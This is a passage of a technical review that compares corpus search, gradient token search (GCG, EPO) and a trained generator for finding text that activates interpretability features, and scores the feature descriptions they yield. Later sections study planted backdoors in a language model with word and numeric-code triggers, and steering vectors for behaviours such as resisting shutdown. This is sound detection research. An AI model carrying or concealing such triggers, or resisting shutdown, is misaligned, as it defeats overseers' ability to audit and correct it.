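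EPO's poor result may partly reflect the fact that it optimized for fluency as well as activation, while the comparison counted only activation. Its six prompts also descend from the same earlier prompts, whereas GCG had six independent attempts. The searches were also short. With 50 rounds and 32 variants of six prompts, EPO would have tested at most 9,600 candidates, compared with 76,800 in Thompson and colleagues' own experiments. The results therefore show which method does best in about 80 seconds on an Nvidia A40 GPU, and a longer search might produce a different order.

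### How token searches fail

Cardoso and colleagues tested how well the gradient predicts useful swaps. They took saved runs for 50 features and generated new swaps along those runs, half using the gradient and half using the model's predictions. They then looked at the gradient rank of every swap that raised the activation.

Among the gradient-guided swaps, a better gradient rank made success only slightly more likely, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top ranks, which is why GCG works. Many good swaps found using the model's own predictions had poor gradient ranks. The worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, so a purely gradient-guided search may miss features that respond to a text's layout.

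The result also depends heavily on luck. In Thompson and colleagues' 60 runs on the "example" neuron, each started from a different random prompt, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated prompts can activate this neuron up to about 5, and it responds mainly to phrases about examples only above that level. A researcher who ran EPO once and reached 2.4 could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

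Some of this variation comes from the starting prompt. On a set of difficult features, Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG did better in 62 percent of cases when it started from text written by a language model instead of random tokens. But even runs from the same starting prompt reached different activations, because GCG chooses its swaps at random. The typical gap between the best and worst runs was 20 percent of the strongest dataset activation. Several short runs from different prompts are therefore usually a better use of time than one long run.

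Many runs stop at a local optimum, where no single swap helps. This is common when an important word consists of two tokens. Suppose the tokenizer splits "estuary" into "est" and "uary", and the prompt has "river" and "side" where those tokens would go. Changing only the first gives "estside", and changing only the second gives "riveruary". Neither is likely to activate the feature or look fluent, so the search never reaches "estuary", even if it is the best choice. EPO's original version allowed only single swaps. The version that Cardoso and colleagues tested could also insert and delete tokens, but it still did worse than plain GCG on most features.

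Features that respond to one particular token are hard to activate for a different reason. Wrong prompts may all produce almost the same activation, which gives the search little guidance until it happens to try the right token. Feature directions also overlap, so small increases in activation may come from other features and lead the search away from that token.

GCG's prompts often mix languages, punctuation and pieces of words. A fluency penalty makes them more probable but also restricts the search. Cardoso and colleagues thought it might help GCG avoid local optima, so they tried four weights between 0.3 and 9 on difficult features. The higher weights lowered the activations, and human raters found the prompts no easier to interpret with a weight of 1. ADAPT avoids some of this reduction in activation by applying its penalty late, which leaves the first rounds mostly unrestricted.

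Other settings involve a similar trade-off. Thompson and colleagues report that drawing swaps from the top 32 tokens at each position instead of the top 512 makes the search settle faster but gives noticeably less fluent prompts. They suggest starting with a small number of tokens and increasing it during the run.

### A generator that takes a direction as input

Token search starts over for each feature, so the results for one don't help with the next. De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take any direction and write text that activates it. They measure the results on the original model, which stays unchanged.

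They pass the direction to the generator by adding it to the activation of a placeholder token in the prompt, after the second of the model's layers. If r is the placeholder's activation and v the direction, the new activation is

r′ = r + |r| × v/|v|,

where |r| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. Suppose r = (6, 8), which has length 10, and v = (0, 0.5). Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), so r′ = (6, 8) + 10 × (0, 1) = (6, 18). A direction ten times as long would give the same result, because the generator receives only where v points.

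An untrained model can't make much use of this extra vector, so training begins with supervised examples. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used eight million pairs of directions and texts. In half of them, the direction is an activation from a web page, and the generator learns to reproduce the text that produced it. In the other half, the direction comes from an SAE feature, and the text is one of that feature's top-activating examples.

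Reinforcement learning then rewards the generator for writing text that activates a given direction. The generator writes eight texts for each direction. The unchanged model processes each text without the added direction, and the reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the model's activations on the last 16 tokens. This model receives only the text, so the generator can't score well just because it was given the direction. A small penalty, 0.014 for a 64-token text, discourages long texts.

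Training makes texts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If eight texts for one direction average 0.70, a text with a reward of 0.78 counts as 0.08 better than average. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran 300 such steps with 2,048 directions each, or about 4.9 million texts in total. Computing the rewards requires no human labels or judgements, so any direction can be used for training.

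### Results on held-out activations

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the generator on the same 486 activations from unseen web documents that they used for their corpus search. They ran GCG and EPO on only 64 of these because both are slow. The table shows the average centred cosine.

| Method | All 486 activations | Subset of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, one text | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| Generator, best of 8 | 0.822 | 0.812 |
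| Generator, best of 64 | 0.850 | – |
| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| EPO | – | 0.396 |
| GCG | – | 0.390 |
| Untrained model with the direction added, best of 8 | 0.191 | – |

A single generated text beat the best corpus window on 92 percent of the activations. The generator's success comes from its training, because the untrained model scored barely higher than the 0.175 for text written with no information about the target. We can't tell how much of the success comes from reinforcement learning, because the researchers didn't compare the two training stages with equal computation.

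One activation came from a news report about breast milk, at the end of the words "milk from different mothers contained". The generator wrote that "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria", which reached a cosine of 0.88, compared with 0.47 for the best corpus window and 0.32 for EPO's text. EPO's text included "a transition zone containing both Tropical species", which seems to match little more than the verb. The generator's text also shares the mothers and the medical setting, but it mentions guts instead of milk.

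The generated texts are also fluent. Gemma 4 31B, a model from a different family, assigned slightly higher probability to similar samples than to the passages the activations came from. GCG's strings were about as improbable as random tokens, with an average cross-entropy of 13.2 under Qwen itself, or a typical probability of about two in a million per token. EPO's average was 4.9, or about 0.7 percent per token.

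The generator has an advantage in this test because half of its training directions were activations from the same kind of web text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also compared it with search on 21 other sources, including foreign-language web pages, program code and mathematics. Each search covered text from the source being tested, usually ten million tokens. The generator did better on 12 sources and worse on seven, and neither method was clearly better on the other two.

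The losses were clearest for Hindi, Thai and the proof languages Lean and Isabelle. Near-copies in the corpus may explain some of the losses on Lean and Isabelle, but the corpus had few near-copies in Hindi or Thai. A high cosine doesn't guarantee text in the right language. A language classifier recognized only 36 percent of the best texts for Greek activations as Greek, compared with 84 percent of the best corpus windows.

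All these results come from one preprint about one generator for one model, so it is not yet clear how well the method works with other generators or models. The researchers also have not tested whether training the generator for much longer would make it produce degenerate text with high cosines.

### Why token search can lose to a corpus

GCG and EPO did worse here than searching ten million tokens of web text, but Thompson and colleagues' prompts beat the strongest examples from 500 million tokens. The two experiments used different targets and scores.

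An SAE feature's activation depends on how far the model's activation extends in one direction, so text can activate the feature even if the rest of the model's activation is unusual. Matching a complete activation is much harder, because the text has to reproduce many properties at once, such as the current word, the topic and the grammar. In a toy model where the feature direction is (1, 0, 0) and the complete activation we want to match is (2, 2, 2), text that produces (2, 9, −5) activates the feature as strongly as the target does but matches only its first coordinate.

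| Text | Activation vector | Dot product with the feature direction | Cosine with the complete activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus passage | (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 0.93 |
| String from token search | (9, −5, 6) | 9 | 0.48 |

The synthesized string activates the feature three times as strongly as the corpus passage, but it matches the complete activation much less closely. Real text has an advantage in matching the complete activation because the target also came from real text, and similar sentences tend to produce similar activations overall. A search that starts from random tokens has to reach that similarity by changing one token at a time.

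The set-up also put GCG and EPO at a disadvantage, because De Schamphelaere and colleagues had them maximize the ordinary cosine but compared the final strings by the centred one. GCG was 0.034 ahead of EPO on the ordinary cosine but had no lead on the centred one. A search that maximized the centred cosine directly might have done better than either. The generator also trained on the ordinary cosine, but it had learned to write natural text first.

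Each search also started from only one random point per target, although results vary widely between starting points. GCG still beat the best corpus window on 20 percent of the 64 activations, and EPO did so on 12 percent. More starting points would probably raise these percentages, but would take more compute.

On SAE features, however, GCG may do better than the generator. It reached higher cosines in an earlier run, though that run used other features and a different version of the generator. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not run GCG on the SAE features in their main experiments, so it is still unclear which method activates them better. In those experiments, the best of eight generated texts activated the feature 89 percent of the time, with most failures among rare features, and exceeded the feature's corpus peak 31 percent of the time.

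### What each method costs

De Schamphelaere and colleagues timed each method on an H200 GPU. Their corpus scan took 54 minutes (3,226 seconds). Dividing that by the time each form of synthesis needs per target gives the number of targets it could handle in the time one scan takes.

| Method | GPU time per target | Targets for the cost of one scan |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, 64 texts | 3.35 seconds | 963 |
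| GCG | 274.5 seconds | 12 |
| EPO | 932 seconds | 3.5 |

For one direction, GCG takes less than a tenth as long as the scan. For 12 directions, the two methods take about the same time, and for more than 12 the scan is faster. Without the fourfold overlap, the scan would take about 13 minutes, and the two methods would take the same time for three directions.

The number of tokens the model processes largely explains these figures. GCG tested 512 strings of 32 tokens in each of 150 rounds, or about 2.5 million tokens for one target. The scan processed 38 million, about 15 times as many. The measured difference is a little smaller, probably because GCG also has to compute gradients. EPO tested almost the same number of strings as GCG but took 3.4 times as long, mostly because it calculated the exact cross-entropy of each one.

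Synthesizing text takes less compute on smaller models. Cardoso and colleagues' runs took 80 seconds on a 2-billion-parameter model, and Thompson and colleagues' took about 200 seconds on a 12-billion-parameter model, using an RTX A6000. The GPUs and search lengths also differ, so we can't use these times to compare the methods.

The 3.35 seconds for the generator covers only writing the 64 texts. Measuring their activations in the original model would add about a quarter of a second at the speed of the scan. The figure also leaves out training, which takes much longer. At the same writing speed, generating the 4.9 million texts for reinforcement learning would take about 70 GPU-hours, enough to run GCG on more than 900 targets. The supervised stage, scoring the texts and updating the generator's weights would add more time.

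A generator therefore makes sense for a team that expects to study thousands of directions in the same model, especially if it will study them one at a time. Someone studying five directions in a newly released model can run GCG or ADAPT the same day.

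## Which rare features each method reaches

Which method will find an input for a feature depends largely on how often natural text activates the feature and whether a partly right input raises its activation. We call the second property partial credit. The less often natural text activates the feature, the more text a corpus search needs. Token search depends on partial credit because it changes a prompt step by step and keeps the changes that raise the activation.

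### Three required tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and one of its features fires only on the tokens "neap", "tide" and "table" in a row. For simplicity, suppose we also know that the prompt should be three tokens long.

If each correct token raises the activation regardless of the other two tokens, we can find the tokens one position at a time. We try all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best, and do the same for the other two positions. That takes at most 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 trials.

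If the activation stays flat until all three tokens are right, we have to try whole combinations, and there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ of them. In an intermediate case, "neap" might raise the activation by itself, while "tide" and "table" raise it only as a pair. Finding all three then takes up to 50,000 + 50,000², or about 2.5 billion, trials.

When De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran GCG, it tested 76,800 strings in 274.5 seconds. The last column shows how long each search would take at that speed.

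| What earns credit | Trials, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each token by itself | 150,000 | 9 minutes |
| One token by itself, the other two only as a pair | 2.5 billion | 103 days |
| Only all three together | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 14,000 years |

Three-token prompts would run faster than their 32-token strings, but not by enough to make the last search practical. A gradient can greatly shorten the first search by indicating which tokens to try, but it can't help much if no single token change makes a difference.

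*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a core limitation of EPO, because a better prompt may require changing several tokens at once. Its two extensions of EPO use a second language model to rewrite several tokens together. This should help with "neap tide table", since a language model given "neap" may well suggest "tide" and "table", but it would not help with three unrelated tokens.

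A corpus search can find an input that activates a feature even if incomplete versions of that input don't. If people write "neap tide table" once every ten million tokens, a scan of 30 million tokens has a 95 percent chance of including it. But if the three tokens were unrelated, and each made up one token in 50,000, they would appear in sequence by chance only about once in 1.25 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

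### Searching below the threshold

An SAE feature's threshold can hide partial credit. The values below are invented, for a version of the feature that gives credit for each token and has a threshold of 1.6.

| Prompt | Value before the threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|
| soup garden lamp | −2.1 | 0 |
| neap garden lamp | 0.3 | 0 |
| neap tide lamp | 1.4 | 0 |
| neap tide table | 5.2 | 5.2 |

A search that looks only at the output can't tell that "neap tide lamp" is close and "soup garden lamp" is not.

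The output also has no gradient for the first three prompts, because the threshold function is flat there. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the same effect in SAE training, where a feature that doesn't activate gets no gradient and can become permanently dead.

The value before the threshold is w · h + b, where w is the feature's direction, h is the model's activation and b is a constant. Its gradient with respect to h is w even when the feature is inactive, so a search can use the gradient from the start. The value also shows how far the feature is from firing. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) separates inactive features with values near zero, which it treats as weakly aligned with the input, from those with strongly negative values, which it interprets as suppressed.

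Using this value reveals any partial credit that the threshold was hiding, but there may be none. Earlier layers might add nothing in the feature's direction unless all three tokens are present. Every wrong prompt would then score about −2, with small differences that come mostly from other, overlapping directions. The gradient would no longer be zero, but following it would not lead to "neap tide table".

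### Four cases

Combining the two properties gives four cases.

| | Partly right inputs raise the activation | Only a complete input raises it |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural text activates the feature often enough to find** | Corpus search and token search both work | Corpus search works |
| **Natural text almost never activates it** | Token search works | Neither works |

"Often enough" depends on how much text the researcher can afford to scan.

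Most features for everyday topics probably belong in the top left. A feature that fires at the end of a standard software licence, and only after its exact wording, would be in the top right. The licence appears on a huge number of web pages, but a token search would have to assemble dozens of tokens before it got any response. The neuron for phrases such as "for example", which Thompson and colleagues studied, is in the bottom left if the goal is to find its highest activations. Each phrase adds to the activation, but ordinary sentences rarely contain several such phrases.

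The backdoors that respond to a phrase such as "SEP code 864" are close to the bottom right. Web text hardly ever contains the phrase, and a wrong code produces almost no response. Someone who knows the form of the trigger can find it by trying all 1,000 three-digit codes, which would take about four seconds at GCG's speed. Without that knowledge, neither a larger corpus nor a longer token search is likely to help.

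Trained generators don't fit neatly into the table, because they don't build up each prompt through small improvements. A generator that recognizes a direction can write "neap tide table" on its first attempt, even if the feature gives no partial credit. Partial credit still matters during training, because reinforcement learning compares several texts for the same direction and learns nothing from them if they all get the same reward.

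### How the generator does on rare features

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested their generator on 512 features from an SAE with 131,072 features. They chose 128 from each quarter of the range of activation densities, measured on ten million tokens of web text. The generator wrote 64 texts for each feature. The table shows the chance that at least one of a given number of texts activates the feature, and compares the highest activation among eight texts with the feature's peak in the corpus.

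| Features | One text fires it | One of 8 fires it | One of 64 fires it | Best of 8, as a share of the corpus peak (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 50% | 62% | 76% | 0.23 |
| Second quarter | 93% | 97% | 99% | 0.94 |
| Third quarter | 97% | 98% | 99% | 0.92 |
| Most common quarter | 93% | 98% | 100% | 0.89 |

The generator does almost equally well on the three more common quarters of features and much worse on the rarest. If each text had a 50 percent chance of activating each rare feature, eight texts would activate more than 99 percent of them. They actually activate 62 percent, so the generator must activate some rare features almost every time and others almost never. Writing more texts improves coverage of the harder features only slowly.

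Thirty-three of the features, or 6.5 percent, didn't fire on any of the 64 texts. Going by the percentages in the table, 31 of these were in the rarest quarter. Seven of the 33 had no activation on any text, even before the threshold was applied. The other 26 activated weakly on at least one text, so a token search starting from that text might be able to raise the activation above the threshold. De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't try this.

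The generator also failed on 29 percent of features for lists and tables, compared with 0.1 percent of features for topics. This is roughly what we would expect if texts that nearly match are more likely to activate topic features weakly. For example, a text about sailing may weakly activate a feature for tides, but a sentence about tables doesn't have the layout of a table. Cardoso and colleagues found that gradients tend to undervalue punctuation and formatting tokens, which suggests that token search has trouble with layout too.

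The results were worse for a larger dictionary of 2,097,152 features. The best of eight texts activated 18 percent of the features in the rarest quarter of the sample, then 33, 52 and 79 percent in the other three quarters. At least 448 of the 512 sampled features had fired 20 times or more in 16 million tokens of web text, so a corpus search would easily find examples. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionary has narrower features, but their experiment doesn't test this.

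This experiment can identify features that the generator misses, but not features that only synthesis can reach. The SAE learned its features from Ultra-FineWeb, the same collection of web text that the researchers searched. It is unlikely to have learned a feature that never fires on that kind of text, so the corpus was almost certain to reach every feature tested. When the researchers later looked for test passages in 16 million tokens of text they had set aside, they found at least one that fired each of the 512 features.

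We also don't know how well token search works for rare features. Cardoso and colleagues compared token searches on features chosen to cover a range of activation densities, but they report the results by layer, not by density.

### Reviving dead features

We could look for features that only synthesis reaches by starting with those that a corpus search has failed to activate. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, using 1,850 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B that were dead according to Neuronpedia. In some of the model's SAEs, up to 29 percent of the features were dead by this measure.

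A dead feature has no examples to learn from, but researchers can still see how it would affect the model's output if it did fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two ways to find out:

- They multiplied the feature's output direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, then took the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.
- They artificially set the feature to a high value while the model processed 32 random passages, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

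A feature that makes the model more likely to write "tide" may well respond to text about tides. For each feature, a language model wrote 150 sentences based on the tokens that feature makes more likely, and a program combined those tokens at random into another 1,450 sequences. A feature counted as revived if any of these 1,600 prompts activated it.

They revived 491 features (62 percent) from SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the model updates. From SAEs trained on the output of the MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons, they revived only 85 (9.1 percent). These percentages imply about 1,726 features in total, not 1,850, so some seem to be missing from the results.

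Of the 576 revived features, 423 (73 percent) fired on a prompt that contained only the start-of-text token and one other token. Partial credit hardly mattered for these features, because the search had to find only one token. The sentences written by the language model activated only 70 of the 576 (12 percent).

A corpus search can easily miss such prompts because so few tokens come at the start of a window. Neuronpedia's scan for one of these SAEs used 36,864 windows. If each began with the special start token, at most 36,864 of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary could have come directly after it. At least 85 percent therefore never appeared in that position, though many of them were probably common elsewhere in the text.

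This makes it hard to know what the revived features respond to. Some may detect the token wherever it appears, and were missed because the scanned text didn't contain it. Others may fire only because the token is in an unusual position. Placing the token in the middle of ordinary sentences would distinguish these possibilities. A comparison with random tokens would show how much the clues from the feature's output contributed.

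The result also doesn't rule out finding these features with a corpus search. Neuronpedia's scan covered only 4.7 million tokens, so a feature that fires several times in ten million tokens could still look dead. To check for this kind of feature, a researcher could run each token in the vocabulary after the start token. That takes about 512,000 tokens, roughly a ninth of the original scan, and tests the whole dictionary at once.

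### Glitch tokens

A few tokens are so rare that even a very large corpus may not contain them. The forum post *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes several that cause strange behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, had its own token, but the models' training data probably contained hardly any text with it. When the researchers asked one version of GPT-3 to repeat the string, it output "distribute".

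Such a mismatch can arise when developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed the tokens while studying how the model's token embeddings group together.

Glitch tokens are unusual inputs, not internal features, but they show that an input can be almost absent from natural text and still be easy to find. The vocabulary of these models has 50,257 tokens, so a researcher can test each one separately, even without feedback on which guesses are close. Without that feedback, the search becomes infeasible only when several tokens have to be right together.

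Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a faster method in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They used the model's weights to pick out tokens that seemed to have had little training, then checked these by asking the model to repeat them. They found such tokens in many different models. Unlike corpus search and token search, their method produces a shortlist before running any prompts.

### Planted triggers

Researchers usually don't know what a rare feature responds to, so it's hard to tell whether a search has missed something. Planting a known trigger in the model solves this. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier, using small patches, visual styles and natural objects.

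Casper and colleagues argued that methods based on a dataset can reveal only the kinds of flaws that its images contain. They therefore tested several ways of synthesizing images and asked people to identify the triggers from the synthesized images. The images helped people identify some triggers, but no method was reliable for all of them. Tools that highlight the important parts of an existing image also often failed, even when the image contained the trigger.

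De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model, using the trigger and output directions of their 48 backdoors. The generator wrote 16 texts for each direction, and the researchers cut them to 32 tokens to match the passages from their corpus search. The table shows how often the texts contained the trigger or one of the output words.

| Direction | Generator | Corpus search |
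|---|---|---|
| Detects an ordinary word, such as "violin" | 69% | 49% |
| Detects a three-digit code | 0% | 5% |
| Produces the output, triggered by a word | 85% | 2% |
| Produces the output, triggered by a code | 21% | 2% |

The gap between 69 and 49 percent for ordinary words is partly due to the choice of backdoors, since the generator's figure covers all 32 backdoors with word triggers and the corpus figure covers only 16. From the results for individual backdoors, we can calculate that the generator named the trigger in 61 percent of its texts for those same 16. It named the trigger at least once for 14 of them, compared with 12 for corpus search. Sixteen backdoors are too few to show clearly which method is better.

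The percentages are also upper bounds. Reversing the signs of both of a backdoor's directions leaves its behaviour unchanged, so a researcher can't tell from the weights which signs are correct. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried both options and kept the better result, which required already knowing the trigger. When the texts from both options are counted, the generator named the word triggers in 35 percent of them.

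For the numeric triggers, none of the generator's 512 texts contained the right code, again counting both ways. About a quarter contained some number, and the texts were often about equations, sums or running totals. They apparently reflected the direction's general connection to numbers, but not the specific number.

The 5 percent for corpus search is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to about 13 passages out of 256, and any passage with the right three digits counted, even if they were part of a price. One of the 16 codes was 911, so passages about the American emergency number alone could account for most of the 13.

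When training the numeric backdoors, the researchers taught the model to respond as usual to codes with one wrong digit, which also removed most of the partial credit for near misses. The finished backdoors responded to 4.5 percent of these codes, compared with 0.1 percent of the other codes they tested. A search that could measure this response would therefore have only a weak signal to follow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared only the generator and corpus search, so we don't know how GCG would have done.

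For the directions that produce the output, the generator's texts were a better clue to what the directions do, but they barely activated them. The generator's best texts had an average cosine of 0.066, about the same as the 0.065 that the best corpus passages reached for random directions. For the output directions, the best corpus passages reached 0.088, although they almost never contained the output words.

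### When a direction may not be enough

After the generator failed to activate 33 features, De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggested that a single direction may not determine the context a feature needs. If so, any model given only the direction will struggle with some features.

A generator could miss a feature that fires on numbers in the third column of a table. The feature's direction might indicate that the text should contain a number, but not that two other columns and several rows must come before it. The generator would then write sentences full of numbers, and none would activate the feature.

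The main evidence for the conjecture is that a language model did write text that activated these features once it had corpus passages to work from, so a model that knew the right context could activate them.

In an earlier version of the backdoors, the researchers trained 16 word triggers in the same sentence. The direction that detected "lighthouse" misled the generator into writing about volcanoes, which were the backdoor's output, not its trigger. The generator recovered only five of the 16 triggers. When each trigger had its own set of sentences, the generator named 22 of 32 triggers in at least half of its texts.

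But the 33 failures could have other causes. The generator may have had too little training on directions of this kind. Its training also rewarded a high cosine, whereas an SAE feature fires only when the dot product is large enough.

If the conjecture is right, other models that interpret a single direction should fail unusually often on the same features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues mention natural-language autoencoders, which write a description of an activation, and activation oracles, which answer questions about one. They have not yet tested this prediction.

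The conjecture doesn't apply to token search, which starts from the same direction but runs every attempt through the model and measures the result. Running GCG or ADAPT on the 33 features would therefore be useful. If token search activated them, the direction would be enough for a method that can check its attempts. If it also failed, a likely reason would be that partly correct inputs don't activate the features any more than wrong ones do, and researchers would still need corpus passages to find inputs for these features.

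## Describing a feature from mined and from synthesized examples

Describing a feature means working out what the examples that activate it have in common. A dictionary of 131,072 features is too large for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually have one language model write the descriptions and another test them. Researchers can also use these tests to compare corpus passages with synthesized text, because better examples should lead to better descriptions.

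### How a model writes a description

Tian and colleagues trace the standard procedure for describing a feature to Bills and colleagues' 2023 work on single neurons. A program collects passages that activate the feature and marks the tokens where the feature fires. A language model called the explainer then reads the marked passages and writes a sentence or two about what they share.

The explainer can only describe the examples it is given. If all the examples for our tide feature are harbour timetables, it will probably describe the feature as "harbour timetables" and leave out the surfing forecasts that also activate it. The description can be accurate for the examples and still wrong about the feature, as with BERT's neurons, whose apparent meaning changed with the corpus.

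De Schamphelaere and colleagues used this procedure to compare corpus search with their trained generator on 512 SAE features. For each feature, the explainer (Claude Sonnet 5) wrote one description from the 16 strongest passages in the ten-million-token scan and another from the 16 strongest of 64 generated texts.

### Scoring a description

To test a description, a second model, the judge, reads it with a set of new passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. Recall is the share of the activating passages that the judge identifies.

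Suppose we test three descriptions of the tide feature on 20 passages that activate it and 20 that do not.

| Description | Activating passages accepted | Recall | Other passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour timetables | 8 of 20 | 40% | 20 of 20 | 70% |
| Tides | 15 of 20 | 75% | 18 of 20 | 82.5% |
| The sea | 19 of 20 | 95% | 9 of 20 | 70% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of other passages that the judge rejects. A judge that guesses at random scores about 50 percent. "Harbour timetables" and "the sea" get the same score, though the first is too narrow and the second too broad. Readers can't see this difference in a paper that reports only balanced accuracy.

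The score also depends on which non-activating passages the researchers choose. A judge can easily reject a passage about tax law under any of the three descriptions, but a passage about river levels is harder to reject. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used ten passages with no activation and ten in which the feature stayed just below its threshold.

They also ran a test called fuzzing, in which the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. This checks whether a description explains where in a passage the feature fires.

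### Synthesized text gives narrower descriptions

The descriptions written from generated texts did much worse, and nearly all of the difference was in recall.

| Examples given to the explainer | Recall | Other passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 strongest corpus passages | 71% | 91% | 81% |
| 16 strongest generated texts | 38% | 99% | 68% |
| 16 generated texts chosen for varied wording | 40% | 98% | 69% |
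| Corpus passages for a different feature | 7% | 94% | 50% |

Given 20 activating passages, the judge would accept about 14 using a description based on corpus text, and seven or eight using one based on generated text. The gap is too large to be noise in the scoring. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues had the judge rescore the corpus-based descriptions, balanced accuracy changed by 0.1 percentage points, and with new test passages it changed by 1.3. Descriptions based on generated text also scored 13 points lower on fuzzing.

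For one feature, the generator's four strongest texts were near-copies of a single sentence about an analysis that had identified many known compounds. The explainer described the feature as a template for such sentences. The strongest corpus passages included one on genes for 81 diseases, one on the target of a cancer drug and one on newly detected variants, and from these the explainer wrote a broader description about reporting scientific discoveries. The corpus-based description had a balanced accuracy of 88 percent, compared with 62 percent for the description based on generated texts.

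Yet the best generated text activated this feature more strongly than anything in the corpus (16.98 compared with 15.71), and activation strength is what token searches and generators are meant to maximize. Synthesis still gave a worse description because the explainer needed several kinds of activating text, and the generator kept producing the same kind.

Synthesized texts can also lead to the better description. For a feature that responds to the word "perpetuate", the corpus passages that activated it most strongly included one about harmful stereotypes and one about religion and science. The explainer's description based on the corpus was that the feature typically fires when negative conditions, stereotypes or inequality continue. The generator produced texts mainly about earthquakes, and the description based on them added related words such as "propagate". That description scored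 88 percent, compared with 72 percent for the corpus-based one. De Schamphelaere and colleagues picked this feature from among the generator's best cases, so it doesn't show how well the method typically works.

### Measuring the variety of the examples

To measure how repetitive the texts are, De Schamphelaere and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct texts in a set. A separate network turns each text into a vector, and the score depends on the cosines between those vectors. Eight copies of one text score 1. If the vectors of different texts have cosines of zero between them, four copies each of two texts score 2, and eight different texts score 8.

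On a sample of 2,000 features, eight generated texts had a median score of 2.2, compared with 2.9 for eight corpus passages. The difference is larger than it looks because the network used to compare the texts gives even unrelated texts a cosine similarity of nearly 0.5, so eight unrelated texts would score only about 5. A second network also scored the corpus passages higher, at 4.5 compared with 3.1 for the generated texts.

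Synthesized text doesn't have to be this repetitive. When a language model read 16 corpus passages for a feature and wrote eight new ones, the new passages scored 3.4, higher than the corpus passages. The generator is probably repetitive largely because it was trained with a reward that didn't encourage it to vary its texts.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues picked 16 of the 64 texts with as few words in common as possible, but recall rose only from 38 to 40 percent, which suggests that repetition alone did not cause the low recall. They think all 64 texts may show only one side of the feature, in which case no selection from them would help. For the tide feature, for example, even the 16 most varied texts might all be harbour timetables.

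Anyone using a generator can check for this problem before writing a description by running a small corpus scan and looking for activating passages unlike any of the generated texts. The scan doesn't have to find the corpus's strongest activation. A few weakly activating passages about surfing would be enough to show that "harbour timetables" is too narrow.

### How fair is the comparison?

The test passages came from web text, as did the corpus examples, so the corpus-based descriptions had an advantage. If web pages about tides are mostly surfing forecasts, both the examples and the test will contain many of them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not run the reverse test, in which the judge would recognize generated texts that activate the feature. A description based on corpus text might not cover many of those texts.

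This advantage doesn't matter to someone who wants to predict when a feature will fire on ordinary web text, because that is exactly what the test measures. It matters more to someone who wants to know everything the feature responds to.

The explainer also received more text in the corpus condition, about 1,020 tokens per feature compared with 545. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not try shorter corpus passages, so some of the gap may come from the difference in length.

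The comparison is also affected by Claude Sonnet 5's refusals to describe some sets of examples. It refused much more often for generated text, leaving 456 features with a score, compared with 506 for corpus text. In the rarest quarter, where the generator also activated fewer features, only 97 of 128 features had a description from generated text. Counting every refusal as a 50 percent score widens the overall gap slightly, to 81 percent for corpus text and 66 percent for generated text.

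None of this seems likely to account for the whole difference in recall, because the gap appeared at every strength of activation, from 27 percentage points for the weakest passages to 37 for some of the stronger ones. But even with the corpus-based descriptions, the judge accepted only 37 percent of the weakest activating passages. An alarm that goes off whenever a feature fires would therefore often go off on text that the feature's description doesn't seem to cover.

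### The opposite result for steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. For example, adding a vector for politeness should make the model write more politely.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues built vectors for 334 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. Each vector was the difference between the average activations on 48 texts with the concept and on 48 without it. They gave each vector to the generator, which had never trained on steering vectors, and also searched ten million tokens of web text for the passages that matched it best. A judge then read eight texts from one method and picked the concept from ten candidates. All ten came from the same genre, such as code or mathematics, so the judge couldn't use genre to rule any out.

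They repeated the test on AxBench's code and mathematics concepts, and on 119 vectors for personality traits and other behaviours, such as narcissism or resisting shutdown. These 119 vectors came from a different method, which adjusts each vector until the model favours statements that fit the behaviour.

| Vectors | Correct from eight generated texts | Correct from eight corpus passages |
|---|---|---|
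| 334 text concepts | 95.8% | 61.4% |
| 128 code concepts | 69.5% | 21.1% |
| 38 mathematics concepts | 42.1% | 31.6% |
| 119 behaviours | 83.7% | 51.3% |

For the text concepts, the judge was correct 93.7 percent of the time with one generated text, almost as often as with eight. We would expect this if the generated texts mostly repeat one another. With one corpus passage, the judge was correct 42.8 percent of the time, and reading more passages helped a lot.

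Most errors on generated text probably have different causes, and some involve the text's form. For a concept about structured lists, all 64 generated texts were lists, but their items were about politics, and the judge chose an answer based on that content. For a concept about past-tense verbs, the judge read the generator's sentences as comparisons.

### Why the two tests might disagree

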